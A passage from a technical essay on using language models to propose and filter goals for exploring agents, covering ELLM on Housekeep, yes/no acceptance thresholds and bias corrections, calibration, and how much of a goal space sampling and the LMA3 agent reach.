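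False rejections and false acceptances affect the agent differently. If the model rejects every proper place for the golf ball, the agent never earns a reward for putting it away correctly, much like the missing pickaxe in Crafter. A false acceptance rewards the agent for putting an object in the wrong place. It can also leave a misplaced object where it is. If the model accepts the spot where the helmet is already lying, picking up the helmet never becomes a goal.

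Du and colleagues pretrained the agents for four million steps, then measured how well they had rearranged the five objects, where 100% means that all five were in correct places. They compared ELLM with random network distillation, with a method that rewards states unlike those already visited, and with an agent that earned reward for each new act of picking up or placing an object. The last comparison isolates what the language model adds, because that agent also learns to move objects but earns the same reward whether or not the placement is sensible.

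ELLM did best in three of the four tasks. Its success rates were much higher in Tasks 1 and 2 than in Tasks 3 and 4, which Du and colleagues attribute to the model's higher accuracy in the first two. The difference matches how often the model accepted correct placements (the first column of percentages), not how often it rejected incorrect ones (the second). Task 3 had the highest rejection rate, but the agent still did worse there than in Tasks 1 and 2. Four tasks are too few to establish this firmly, especially as they also differ in their objects and layouts. But it makes sense that recognising correct placements would matter more, because an agent trained only on accepted goals can reach a rejected one only by accident.

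After pretraining, the agents trained for another million steps with rewards for correct placements. ELLM matched or beat the other methods, especially where pretraining had gone well. Continuing to train the same network, which had failed in Crafter, worked here because the goals the model accepted were close to the ones people had chosen. However, the version that reads its goals got worse at first. Du and colleagues suspect this happened because the program encodes all the goals as one piece of text, so changing one goal changes the whole input.

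ELLM also matched or beat the others when a new agent drew some of its exploratory moves from the pretrained one, though the novelty-seeking methods came closer. Housekeep favours ELLM because the final task was to put objects where people think they belong, which is almost exactly what the program had queried the model about. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately chose a setting where reasonable goals would help a great deal.

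### Why most accepted goals can be wrong

A rejection rate of 93.8% sounds high, but there are far more wrong placements than correct ones. Take the invented room with 5 objects and 20 receptacles, and suppose that each object has exactly one correct place. Of the 100 pairs, 5 are correct and 95 are wrong. With the rates from Task 1, the model accepts

- 0.857 × 5 ≈ 4.3 correct pairs
- (1 − 0.938) × 95 ≈ 5.9 wrong pairs

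so only 4.3 of the 10.2 accepted goals, or about 42%, are right. The same calculation for all four tasks gives:

| Rates from | Correct pairs accepted | Wrong pairs accepted | Share of accepted goals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 42% |
| Task 2 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 32% |
| Task 3 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 30% |
| Task 4 | 3.3 | 11.8 | 22% |

In general, let π be the share of candidates that are worthwhile (the base rate), r the share of those that the model recognises, and s the share of the others that it rejects. The share of accepted goals that are worthwhile is

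rπ / [ rπ + (1 − s)(1 − π) ]

The share of accepted goals that are correct depends on the base rate as well as the model. If 10 of the 100 pairs were correct instead of 5, 61% of the accepted goals would be correct at Task 1's rates. A longer list usually lowers the base rate, because most of the added pairs are silly, so a smaller share of the accepted goals is correct.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure in such cases. With Task 1's rates, the model answers about 93% of the 100 questions correctly, while a program that rejected everything would score 95% but give the agent no goals.

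The filter is still useful. At Task 1's rates, it raises the share of correct goals from 5% to 42%. The agent has about 10 goals to practise instead of 100, including more than four of the five correct ones. Better answers would help most by reducing false acceptances. A model that accepted 95% of correct pairs and rejected 99% of wrong ones would raise the share of correct goals to 83%.

In this calculation, the share of accepted goals that are correct is almost the same in Task 2 (32%) and Task 3 (30%), but the ELLM agent was much more successful in Task 2. If the two rooms had similar base rates, this share can't explain the difference. At Task 2's rates, the model accepts 4.4 of the 5 correct pairs, compared with only 2.5 at Task 3's, so it again looks as though missing good goals hurt the agent more than including bad ones.

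### Moving the threshold

Nothing requires the threshold to be zero. A program can accept a goal only if L(g) exceeds some other number τ. Raising τ removes wrong goals but also some correct ones, and lowering it has the opposite effect. For the same room of 100 pairs, the trade might look like this (all the counts are invented):

| Accept if L(g) is above | Same as q(g) above | Correct pairs accepted, of 5 | Wrong pairs accepted, of 95 | Share correct |
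|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 3 | 2 | 60% |

The best threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose for the moment that q(g) really is the probability that the goal is worthwhile. If accepting a bad goal costs A and rejecting a good one costs R, the expected cost of accepting is (1 − q)A and that of rejecting is qR. Accepting is the better choice when

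q > A / (A + R)

A threshold of 0.5 is appropriate when missing a good goal is as bad as practising a useless one. If missing a good goal is nine times as bad, which may be realistic when later skills depend on that goal, the threshold should be 0.1, or −2.2 in log-odds. A robot that could break something by pursuing a bad goal needs a threshold well above 0.5.

In practice q(g) may be systematically too high or too low, for instance because a model tends to answer "no". Lin used 880 combinations of model, prompt and scoring method to rate 189 interviews for signs of depression. Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, were almost equally good at ranking people who had screened positive on a questionnaire above those who had not. But with the same cut-off, Qwen would flag 24 people out of 100 and Mistral 80, because the cut-off fell in a different place on each model's scale.

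Lin then reset each cut-off using 40 people whose questionnaire results were known, so that the share flagged matched the share who had screened positive. Average accuracy on the remaining people rose from 61% to 75%. These decisions came from a sum of symptom ratings rather than a single yes or no, but the same method applies to yes/no acceptance. A designer could label some of the pairs by hand and use those labels to choose τ.

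The low base rate makes this harder for goals. About 30% of the people in the interviews had screened positive, so a sample of 40 would contain about 12 positive cases. A random sample of 40 pairs from the invented room would contain only 2 correct ones, too few to show how many good goals a stricter threshold would lose. The designer would do better to label the pairs with the highest log-odds, which should include most of the correct ones. Open-ended generation has no comparable threshold, because a goal the model doesn't write has no score.

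### Placements on which people differ

Some of the model's errors in Housekeep were reasonable. It accepted a vase on the living-room table, which the benchmark counts as wrong, and rejected a pan in the living-room cabinet, which the benchmark counts as correct. Du and colleagues attribute these errors to ambiguities in the benchmark's answers, which probably arise because people disagree.

The way Kant and colleagues built the benchmark supports this explanation. A placement counts as correct only if at least six of ten participants chose it, so a spot that half of them consider proper counts as wrong. Even after the researchers set aside the two most discordant answers of every ten, about 90% of the data showed only fair to moderate agreement. Agreement was high for tools and stationery, which have usual places, and low for fruit, medicines and packaged food, which people keep in cabinets,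 on counters or in the fridge. Seven of the twenty objects in the ELLM tasks are food or drink. Given this disagreement, a person answering the same questions would also have scored below 100%.

But disagreement probably doesn't explain why the model did worse in Tasks 3 and 4, because the food and drink items are spread fairly evenly, with two in each of the first three tasks and one in the last.

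The wording of the question may also contribute. The benchmark records what most people would do, while the question in the ELLM prompt is where the robot should store an object. Nguyen and colleagues asked their models both kinds of question, whether they agreed with a statement and whether most people would. On average the two answers differed about 10% of the time, mostly for aphorisms. The gap may well be smaller for vases and pans, but a designer who wants the majority's view can ask for it directly.

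## How far can the Yes/No comparison be trusted?

Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. In yes/no acceptance, anything that makes "Yes" or "No" more probable in general, including the question's wording, will change which goals the agent practises.

### A lean towards "no"

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, a habit called acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do the same. Braun asked five models 3,394 questions in English, 755 in German and 3,453 in Polish, in several wordings. The neutral wording offered two options, for example whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". Two other wordings were "Is this clause valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", both with a request to answer only yes or no.

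A consistent model would answer "no" to the second wording as often as it chose "void", and "no" to the third as often as it chose "valid". The English counts were far from that ("valid" and "void" stand here for the first and second option of every question):

| Model | Chose "void" | "No" to "Is it valid?" | Chose "valid" | "No" to "Do you disagree that it is valid?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 479 | 1,391 | 2,915 | 1,390 |
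| Mistral Small 24B | 690 | 2,088 | 2,704 | 734 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 409 | 996 | 2,985 | 1,605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 1,768 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 2,129 | 1,476 |

Asking a yes/no question instead of offering two options raised the number of answers equivalent to "void" by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models also answered "no" to the "disagree" question more often than they had chosen "void", so Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means.

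That last comparison is doubtful. In the "disagree" wording, "no" corresponds to "valid", and all five models answered "no" less often than they had chosen "valid". A tendency to reject the statement, whether that takes a "yes" or a "no", would explain the counts at least as well. The models may also have misread the double negative.

Some of the extra "no" answers were correct. In three of the five models, the yes/no question increased correct rejections by a larger percentage than wrong ones. The neutral wording also always listed the "valid" option first, so a preference for the first option could have inflated the number of "valid" answers under that wording.

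Braun's finding may not carry over to goals. All the texts came from the legal domain, Braun tried only one prompt for each wording, and German and Polish showed no clear pattern. In German, GPT-4o answered "no" 24% less often than it had chosen the second option. Braun also used written answers rather than log-probabilities.

If the lean does carry over, it lowers the yes/no log-odds L(g) of every goal. Suppose it lowers them by 1. A goal that should have log-odds of 0.5 now has −0.5, so the program rejects it, while goals at 4 or −4 get the same decision as before. The lean therefore affects decisions on goals the model is unsure about, causing more false rejections and fewer false acceptances. ELLM's model showed a similar pattern in Housekeep, though that pattern has other possible causes.

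### Two corrections and a worked example

A program can ask about each goal in both directions. Let L₊ be the log-odds of "Yes" for "Should you store the lantern on the shelf?" and L₋ the log-odds for "Would it be wrong to store the lantern on the shelf?" The corrected score is

S(g) = (L₊ − L₋) / 2

Suppose the model's answers combine a judgment s about the goal with a bias b toward the word "Yes" or "No". Then L₊ = s + b and L₋ = −s + b, so subtracting L₋ from L₊ cancels b and leaves 2s.

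The other correction uses a content-free question, one with the same form but no particular goal in it. Its log-odds, L₀, estimate how the model answers when it has nothing to judge, and the program subtracts them from the log-odds of every goal. These invented probabilities show both corrections:

| Question | Yes | No | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should you store the lantern on the shelf? | 0.36 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
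| Would it be wrong to store the lantern on the shelf? | 0.10 | 0.86 | −2.15 |
| Should you store the lantern in the sink? | 0.03 | 0.94 | −3.44 |
| Would it be wrong to store the lantern in the sink? | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Should you store the object in the place? | 0.20 | 0.75 | −1.32 |

The uncorrected rule rejects the shelf, since −0.51 is below zero. But the model answers "no" even more confidently when asked whether the shelf would be wrong. Asking in both directions gives a score of (−0.51 + 2.15)/2 = 0.82 for the shelf and (−3.44 − 0.79)/2 = −2.12 for the sink, so the program now accepts the shelf and still rejects the sink. Subtracting the content-free log-odds gives nearly the same scores, −0.51 + 1.32 = 0.81 for the shelf and −3.44 + 1.32 = −2.12 for the sink.

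The two corrections would not always agree so well. Correcting with the content-free question takes one extra query for the whole list. It subtracts the same number from every goal's score, so it only moves the threshold, here from 0 to −1.32, and doesn't change the order of the goals. Asking in both directions doubles the number of queries and can change the order, because L₋ differs from goal to goal.

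Both corrections can also fail. Even a content-free question has some content. Most objects don't belong in most places, so "no" may be a sensible answer to the last question in the table. Subtracting its log-odds would then make the program accept too many goals. Reversing the question removes a preference for one word but not a tendency to reject goals. If the model undervalues every goal by d, then L₊ = s − d and L₋ = −s + d, so the corrected score is s − d, which still contains the error. Braun's counts suggest this is a real possibility.

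### When the first word is not the answer

A chat model may begin its reply with "Sure" or a remark about the room instead of "Yes" or "No". Its first word may also be misleading, as in "No doubt it belongs on the shelf", which starts with "No" but means yes.

Studies from 2024 found that the written answers of chat models of the time often differed from the answers indicated by their first-token probabilities. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gave six models 414 multiple-choice questions about public issues and compared the most probable option letter with the option each model chose in its written reply. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals explained part of the mismatch, but much of it remained when they were excluded. On exam questions, which the 7B model refused less often, its mismatch was still 51.4%, and its accuracy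 was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by written answer.

Solved examples in the prompt did not reliably help. With the largest Llama 2 model, the first-token method picked "C" for about 85% of the questions when the prompt contained a dummy question with the answer "C", compared with 32% when the prompt only asked for a reply starting with a letter. The solved examples in the Housekeep prompt could have biased the model's answers in a similar way.

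A follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found that written answers were also more robust to typos and reordered options, at least in models with a high mismatch. Part of the problem was that Gemma 7B usually began by repeating "Answer:", so its choice came a few tokens later. The researchers also tried PriDe, a method that estimates a model's preference for particular option letters and removes it. In the two models whose mismatch exceeded 50%, the written answers were still less biased than the corrected first tokens.

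A simple remedy is prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's reply for it. The program inserts a phrase such as "my answer is:" after the marker that opens the model's turn, then reads the probabilities of the next token. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight models on 14 benchmarks. Average accuracy rose for every model, by between 1.8 and 25.9 percentage points. Adding an instruction to answer only with one of the options worked less consistently.

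Their results on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, separate the format of the answer from its content:

| Model | Top token is an option letter: without → with prefilling | Accuracy when comparing only the letters: without → with prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% → 99.3% | 63.1% → 68.4% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9% → 97.0% | 68.9% → 69.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% → 61.9% | 65.1% → 66.0% |
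| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% → 41.2% | 76.4% → 79.7% |

Without prefilling, Llama 3.1 would have started its answer with something other than a letter more than 90% of the time, yet comparing the letters' probabilities was nearly as accurate as with prefilling. A low total probability for the valid answers is therefore a warning, but it doesn't prove that the comparison is useless. Some models do fail badly without prefilling. Gemma 2 9B scored 33.9% on the same questions, compared with 72.1% with prefilling.

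Cappelletti and colleagues tested option letters, but yes/no questions may be easier. When Braun asked for only "Yes" or "No", 99.4% of the replies contained nothing else. To check their own model, a designer can have it write out its answers for about 50 goals and count how often they differ from the first-token decisions.

### Whether better goals get higher log-odds

A model that leans towards "no" may still give good goals higher log-odds of "yes" than bad ones, and a different threshold would then correct its decisions. Changing the threshold won't help if the model ranks the goals in the wrong order.

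Simple accuracy can't distinguish these. An experiment in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The chat version of Mistral 7B gave the more plausible sentence the higher log-probability in 73% of pairs. When asked whether each sentence was plausible, yes or no, it got both sentences of a pair right only 46% of the time.

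The yes/no test is stricter, since guessing would get 25% of pairs right instead of 50%. A model that answered "yes" to everything would score zero, even if its log-odds were always higher for the plausible sentence. The base version of Mistral, without chat training, scored 14%, which is worse than guessing and consistent with a strong lean towards one answer.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen good goal scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it. Suppose two good goals have log-odds of 1.2 and −0.3, and three bad ones have 0.4, −1.0 and −2.0. The good goal scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a good goal and a bad one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 1 means every good goal scores higher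 than every bad one, and random scores would give about 0.5. Below 0.5, the bad goals tend to score higher.

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, measured how far such a comparison can be trusted, using a question much like the one in yes/no acceptance. Five small models answered multiple-choice questions, and a program then asked each model whether its own answer was true or false. The score was the log-odds of "True" against "False", summed over spellings. Phalod compared it with two forms of candidate scoring, which need no second question. Both give the probability of the chosen option, one computed from its average log-probability per token and the other from its total log-probability.

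| Model | ARC: average | ARC: total | ARC: true/false | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: total | TruthfulQA: true/false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
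| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the true/false question ranked answers much better than the average log-probability did for Qwen and Phi-2. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the true/false question did worse than the average for three of the five models and worse than the total log-probability for all five. The comparison with the total is imperfect because the total sometimes selects a different answer. TinyLlama scored 0.363, which means that its wrong answers usually got more confidence than its right ones. The prompt's wording also mattered, since presenting the task as an audit raised the smaller Qwen's TruthfulQA score from 0.548 to 0.620.

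With Qwen2.5 7B, a program that raised the threshold until no more than 10% of the accepted answers were wrong could keep 46% of answers on ARC but only 0.3% on TruthfulQA. Raising the threshold improves a list of accepted goals only if the wrong goals score lower than the right ones.

Household placements are probably more like the science questions, since most of what people write about where things belong is true. A game that changes the rules of a well-known one could be more like TruthfulQA, because the model would have learned plausible but wrong answers from text about the original. Ranking candidate goals may also be easier than Phalod's task, because many candidate goals are absurd, while every wrong answer in that task was one the model had just preferred to the alternatives.

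### Calibration, and a threshold from labelled goals

Scores that rank goals well may still not be usable as probabilities. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the goals it gives a rescaled probability q of about 0.8 are worthwhile. Expected calibration error, a common measure of miscalibration, is calculated by sorting answers into ten groups by confidence and averaging the gap between the confidence and the share correct in each group, weighted by group size. For Qwen2.5 7B on ARC, Phalod found that replacing the average log-probability with the true/false question raised this error from 0.166 to 0.239, even though it also raised the AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886. Phi-2 improved on both measures.

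The threshold based on the costs of the two mistakes, A/(A + R), needs calibrated probabilities. A program can estimate them from labelled goals by fitting

q′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·L + c)))

where a and c are the values that make the labels most probable. The number c shifts all the log-odds and so corrects a lean towards "no". The number a makes the probabilities more or less extreme. A popular shortcut, temperature scaling, adjusts only a. It can improve calibration, but it never changes whether log-odds are above or below zero, so it can't rescue a goal that the lean has pushed under the line.

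With few labels, it is simpler to choose the threshold directly. Suppose a designer labels ten pairs. The good ones have log-odds of 2.1, 1.0, −0.2, −0.5 and −1.4, and the bad ones 0.4, −0.9, −1.8, −2.5 and −3.1. If rejecting a good goal costs three times as much as accepting a bad one, the totals are:

| Accept if L(g) is above | Bad goals accepted | Good goals rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
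| 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| −0.7 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| −1.6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −2.0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The best threshold here is −1.6. It corrects for the lean even if we don't know whether the cause was the word "no", the wording of the question or a general tendency to reject. However, the choice depends on a single good pair at −1.4, without which −0.7 would have been best. The labelled pairs also have to include scores well below zero, because that is where the wrongly rejected goals are.

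### Models that reason, and missing probabilities

DeepSeek-R1-Distill comes from a family of models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. In Phalod's tests it had to answer at once, and it got 27.8% of the ARC questions right, little better than guessing among four options. The experiments can't show whether the missing reasoning caused the low score, but they do show that a reasoning model's first-token score may be weak evidence of how it performs in normal use.

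Reading the probabilities after the reasoning raises a different problem. Let z be the reasoning that the model writes. Its overall probability of answering yes is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

p(Yes | x, g) = Σ p(z | x, g) · p(Yes | x, g, z), summed over all z

Once the model has written "so the shelf is a good place for it", its next answer is almost certain to be "Yes". The log-odds at that point mostly reflect the conclusion of one sampled argument. Another sample might have reached the opposite conclusion and made "No" almost certain instead.

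Some providers don't always supply the log-probabilities the comparison needs. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as it stood in late November 2026, a program can request them only if it turns reasoning off. That is possible with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that GPT-6 Astra returns no log-probabilities. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that earlier models returned empty log-probabilities whenever the developer forced the answer into a fixed format.

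In October 2026, OpenAI released the Decisions API, a service for questions with a fixed type of answer. It accepts up to 400 questions per request, which would suit a long list of candidate goals. But the release notes include nothing about probabilities, and without them a designer can't adjust the threshold for accepting a goal. Researchers who need the full distribution can run a model with downloadable weights, as Phalod and Cappelletti and colleagues did.

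With any provider, one can instead ask the same question several times and count the answers. If k of n replies are "yes", then k/n estimates the model's probability of answering yes. With a reasoning model, each reply includes fresh reasoning, so k/n estimates the average in the formula above. Counting also avoids the first-token problem, because the program reads the final answer.

The estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true probability. At p = 0.6, that is 0.15 for 10 replies and 0.05 for 100. The chance that the majority of replies gives the wrong decision depends heavily on how close the case is:

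| Model's probability of "yes" | 5 replies | 25 replies | 101 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A program can save queries by asking five times and continuing only when the replies disagree.

Counting replies works poorly for thresholds far from 0.5. If 20 replies are all "no", the probability of "yes" could still be as high as about 14% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), so a designer who accepts goals above 10% to avoid missing good ones can't decide from 20 replies. The log-odds would separate a goal at −2 from one at −6 with a single query, while 20 replies could all be "no" for both. Repetition also doesn't remove a bias towards rejection, because every reply has the same bias. The program still has to reverse the question or use labelled goals to correct it, and with 25 replies for each of 100 pairs, it would need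 2,500 replies before asking any reversed questions.

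## How much of a large goal space does each method reach?

Coverage is the share of the worthwhile goals in a goal space that a method yields. A method can have low coverage even if every goal it suggests is good. In open-ended generation, coverage depends on how the model spreads its probability over the goals it could write. In yes/no acceptance, it depends on which goals are on the list of candidates, how many of the good ones the model accepts, and how many questions the designer can ask.

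### Coverage from repeated suggestions

A model that writes by sampling gives almost every string some probability, so in principle it could suggest any goal. But a goal with a probability of one in a million may as well be missing. If p is the probability that a suggestion is a particular goal, the chance that the goal appears at least once in n independent suggestions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

since (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n suggestions are something else. For M worthwhile goals with probabilities p₁ … p_M, the expected coverage is the average of these chances:

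C(n) = (1/M) Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Suppose a game has 100 worthwhile goals and the model suggests only those. Ten of them share 90% of the probability equally, so each has a 9% chance of being suggested. The other 90 share the remaining 10% equally, or about 0.11% each.

| Suggestions | Favourites found, of 10 | Other goals found, of 90 | Coverage | Coverage if all 100 were equally probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
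| 10 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 7% | 10% |
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 19% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 60.4 | 70% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 90.0 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

After 100 suggestions, the program has received each favourite about nine times but only about a tenth of the other goals. It needs about 3/p suggestions, or 2,700 here, for a 95% chance of receiving a particular rare goal.

Sampling settings such as the temperature T change these numbers. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If every goal were a single token, a temperature of 2 would reduce the favourites' share from 90% to 50%, and 100 suggestions would cover 48% of the goals instead of 19%. The higher temperature would also make senseless goals more probable, which the example leaves out.

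Top-p sampling reduces coverage. The program keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold and discards the rest. In the same example, a threshold of 0.9 would keep only the ten most probable goals, so coverage would never exceed 10%, however many suggestions the program collected.

An agent's situation also changes as it plays, and each goal's probability changes with it. If p_ij is the probability of goal i in situation j, and the program collects n_j suggestions there, the chance that the goal ever appears is

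1 − Π (1 − p_ij)^(n_j), multiplied over all situations j

The model might suggest a furnace with probability 0.001 in most situations but 0.2 when the player is carrying stone. Ten suggestions in situations like that would have an 89% chance of including a furnace. Captions can therefore contribute a lot to spreading suggestions over the goal space, provided the agent reaches the right situations. An agent that never makes a wood pickaxe, for example, never carries stone. If the program stores its answers, returning to a familiar caption does not increase n_j.

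### How much language models repeat themselves

Real models tend to give similar responses when asked the same thing repeatedly. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They converted the responses to vectors and measured their cosine similarity. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between two responses from the same model was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine words when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth.

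They also tried min-p sampling, which is meant to increase variety. It discards tokens that are much less probable than the most probable one, which makes a high temperature usable. With min-p, 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute what these numbers mean. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a rough length, so they will be similar even if their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with answers to unrelated requests, where the median similarity is only about 0.11. They themselves call this a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues looked instead at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. They identified these in two ways, by having a language model label the ideas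 and by grouping the vectors into clusters:

| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, with min-p sampling (Jiang and colleagues) | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, according to a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different clusters of vectors | 61% | 32% |

A similarity of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea. But the original pairs pass 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the repetition is real.

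For goals, the ideas matter more than the wording, because "chop a tree" and "cut down a tree" are the same goal. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time and described two groups of answers, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues later labelled the ideas in the responses. Of 2,150 original responses, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used anything to do with weaving. The original responses contained 144 different comparisons, many of them rare, or 78 without one model that answered with brainstormed lists. In 750 new responses from 15 models, 80.5% used the river, 18.4% a sculptor and 13.6% a weaver (some responses offered several metaphors).

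The reanalysis replaces the two clusters with one very common idea and many rare ones, much like the invented game above. This suggests that the problem is more about how many responses a program must collect, since the rare ideas do turn up, but only among many repeats of the river idea. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so other requests should give more variety.

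Neither paper compared the models with people. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, using 390 requests in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered. They ran each of 23 models with downloadable weights 50 times per request. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people.

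The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could have distorted the comparison, but the gap between people and a single model hardly changed when the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters. The gap also remained when they counted shared strings of letters instead of comparing vectors. Comparing one model with several people is a little unfair, since nobody can resample a person, but different models were also more alike than different people in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque.

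Models repeat themselves more than a group of people would, but less than the first similarity scores suggested. Switching models gave more variety than asking the same one again, which is a reason to spread queries over several models. However, all three papers studied requests for text, and none measured goals for an agent, where the caption already limits the choice.

### Prompts that widen the range

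A designer can get more varied responses by asking for them. Schaeffer and colleagues took a request for metaphors on 12 topics and tested five rewordings of it. One asked for something original, and another told the model that it is a poet known for startling images. All five made the responses more varied on most vector-based measures. With the poet prompt, a typical model's responses spread over 28.9 effective dimensions, up from 17.4. Jiang and colleagues had concluded from the failure of min-p that training had to be part of the solution, but an easy change to the prompt can at least increase measured variety.

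The poet prompt barely changed the number of ideas, though. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this with the effective number, exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), which is the number of equally common ideas that would be as varied. (The invented game has an effective number of about 17, although 100 goals are possible.) It rose from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt, a change that could easily be chance. The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a language model could classify. But the share of responses that the model could not classify roughly doubled, which makes both results hard to interpret. A prompt like this may give an agent many new phrasings but few new goals.

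Giving the model examples may work better than telling it to be original. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model writing tasks for its own training, left to itself, favours tidy and familiar tasks and neglects rare but demanding ones. They had models write 1,000 tasks each and calculated a Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct tasks from how similar they are in meaning. Without examples, the best scores were 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4 and 11.1 for GPT-5.5. When the prompt drew on a whole collection of 175 prewritten tasks, the score rose to 29.1. The collection itself scored 20.0, so the model did not just imitate it.

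Methods that built on single examples from the collection produced about as much variety as the collection itself. The Vendi score is also computed from vectors, so some of the gain may again reflect differences in wording. Still, the most successful remedy needed a broad sample of tasks to start from, which a designer in an unfamiliar environment may not have.

A program can also show the model its earlier suggestions and ask for a different one. The suggestions are then no longer independent, and coverage can grow much faster than the formula predicts. If the model never repeated itself, it would cover all 100 goals in 100 suggestions. In practice, it may start rewording old goals.

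### Goals that nobody listed

Coverage is the share of a known set of goals that a method reaches, so it doesn't count worthwhile goals outside that set. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) presented LMA3, an agent designed to invent such goals. LMA3 plays a text game set in a kitchen with potatoes, apples, herbs, furniture and tools. The game has 143 possible actions and no goals of its own, and each episode lasts 25 steps.

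LMA3 uses ChatGPT in three roles. After each episode, a relabeler reads the record of what the agent did and describes up to ten goals that it achieved, whether or not it was trying to. A reward function then checks each description. After 4,000 episodes, LMA3 adds a goal generator, which reads the record of the last episode and up to 60 goals that the agent has already reached, then combines two to four of these goals into a more ambitious one. The agent pursues the new goal by replaying the stored actions for each part in turn, which works because the kitchen is the same in every episode.

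In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 different goal descriptions. For comparison, Colas and colleagues had written a list of 69 goals by combining the game's actions with its objects. LMA3's goals included many that no such list would contain, such as wasting food, putting an ingredient on a dining chair instead of the counter, or using all three types of potato in one dish.

The figure of 9,000 overstates the variety of goals because it counts distinct texts, so "grab the knife" and "pick up the knife" count as two. The goal generator added only slightly to the number. Most of the goals came from descriptions of what the agent had done, so the agent's exploration limited them as much as the range of goals ChatGPT could produce. The generator's own suggestions all had the agent prepare a recipe, with varying ingredients. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the narrow setting,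 although a model that strongly favours a few kinds of goal would produce the same pattern.

The prompt mattered here as well. When the researchers replaced 11 simple examples in the relabeler's prompt with more abstract ones, such as opening three containers, the agent found more goals and more complex ones.

LMA3 also covered almost all of the list. When the researchers searched the agent's stored actions with an exact checker, they found ways to achieve 98% of the 69 goals, including some the relabeler had not mentioned. Goals that don't come from a list also need a judge that can handle any sentence. ChatGPT, which filled that role, missed 9% of the successes and accepted 9% of the failures when compared with human labels for 100 episodes.

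The experiments took 550,000 calls to ChatGPT and cost about $4,400 at 2023 prices. A single run cost about $240. Colas and colleagues estimated that training a neural network to handle changing surroundings would take about a hundred times as many episodes, or $22,400 per run.

### What a list can reach

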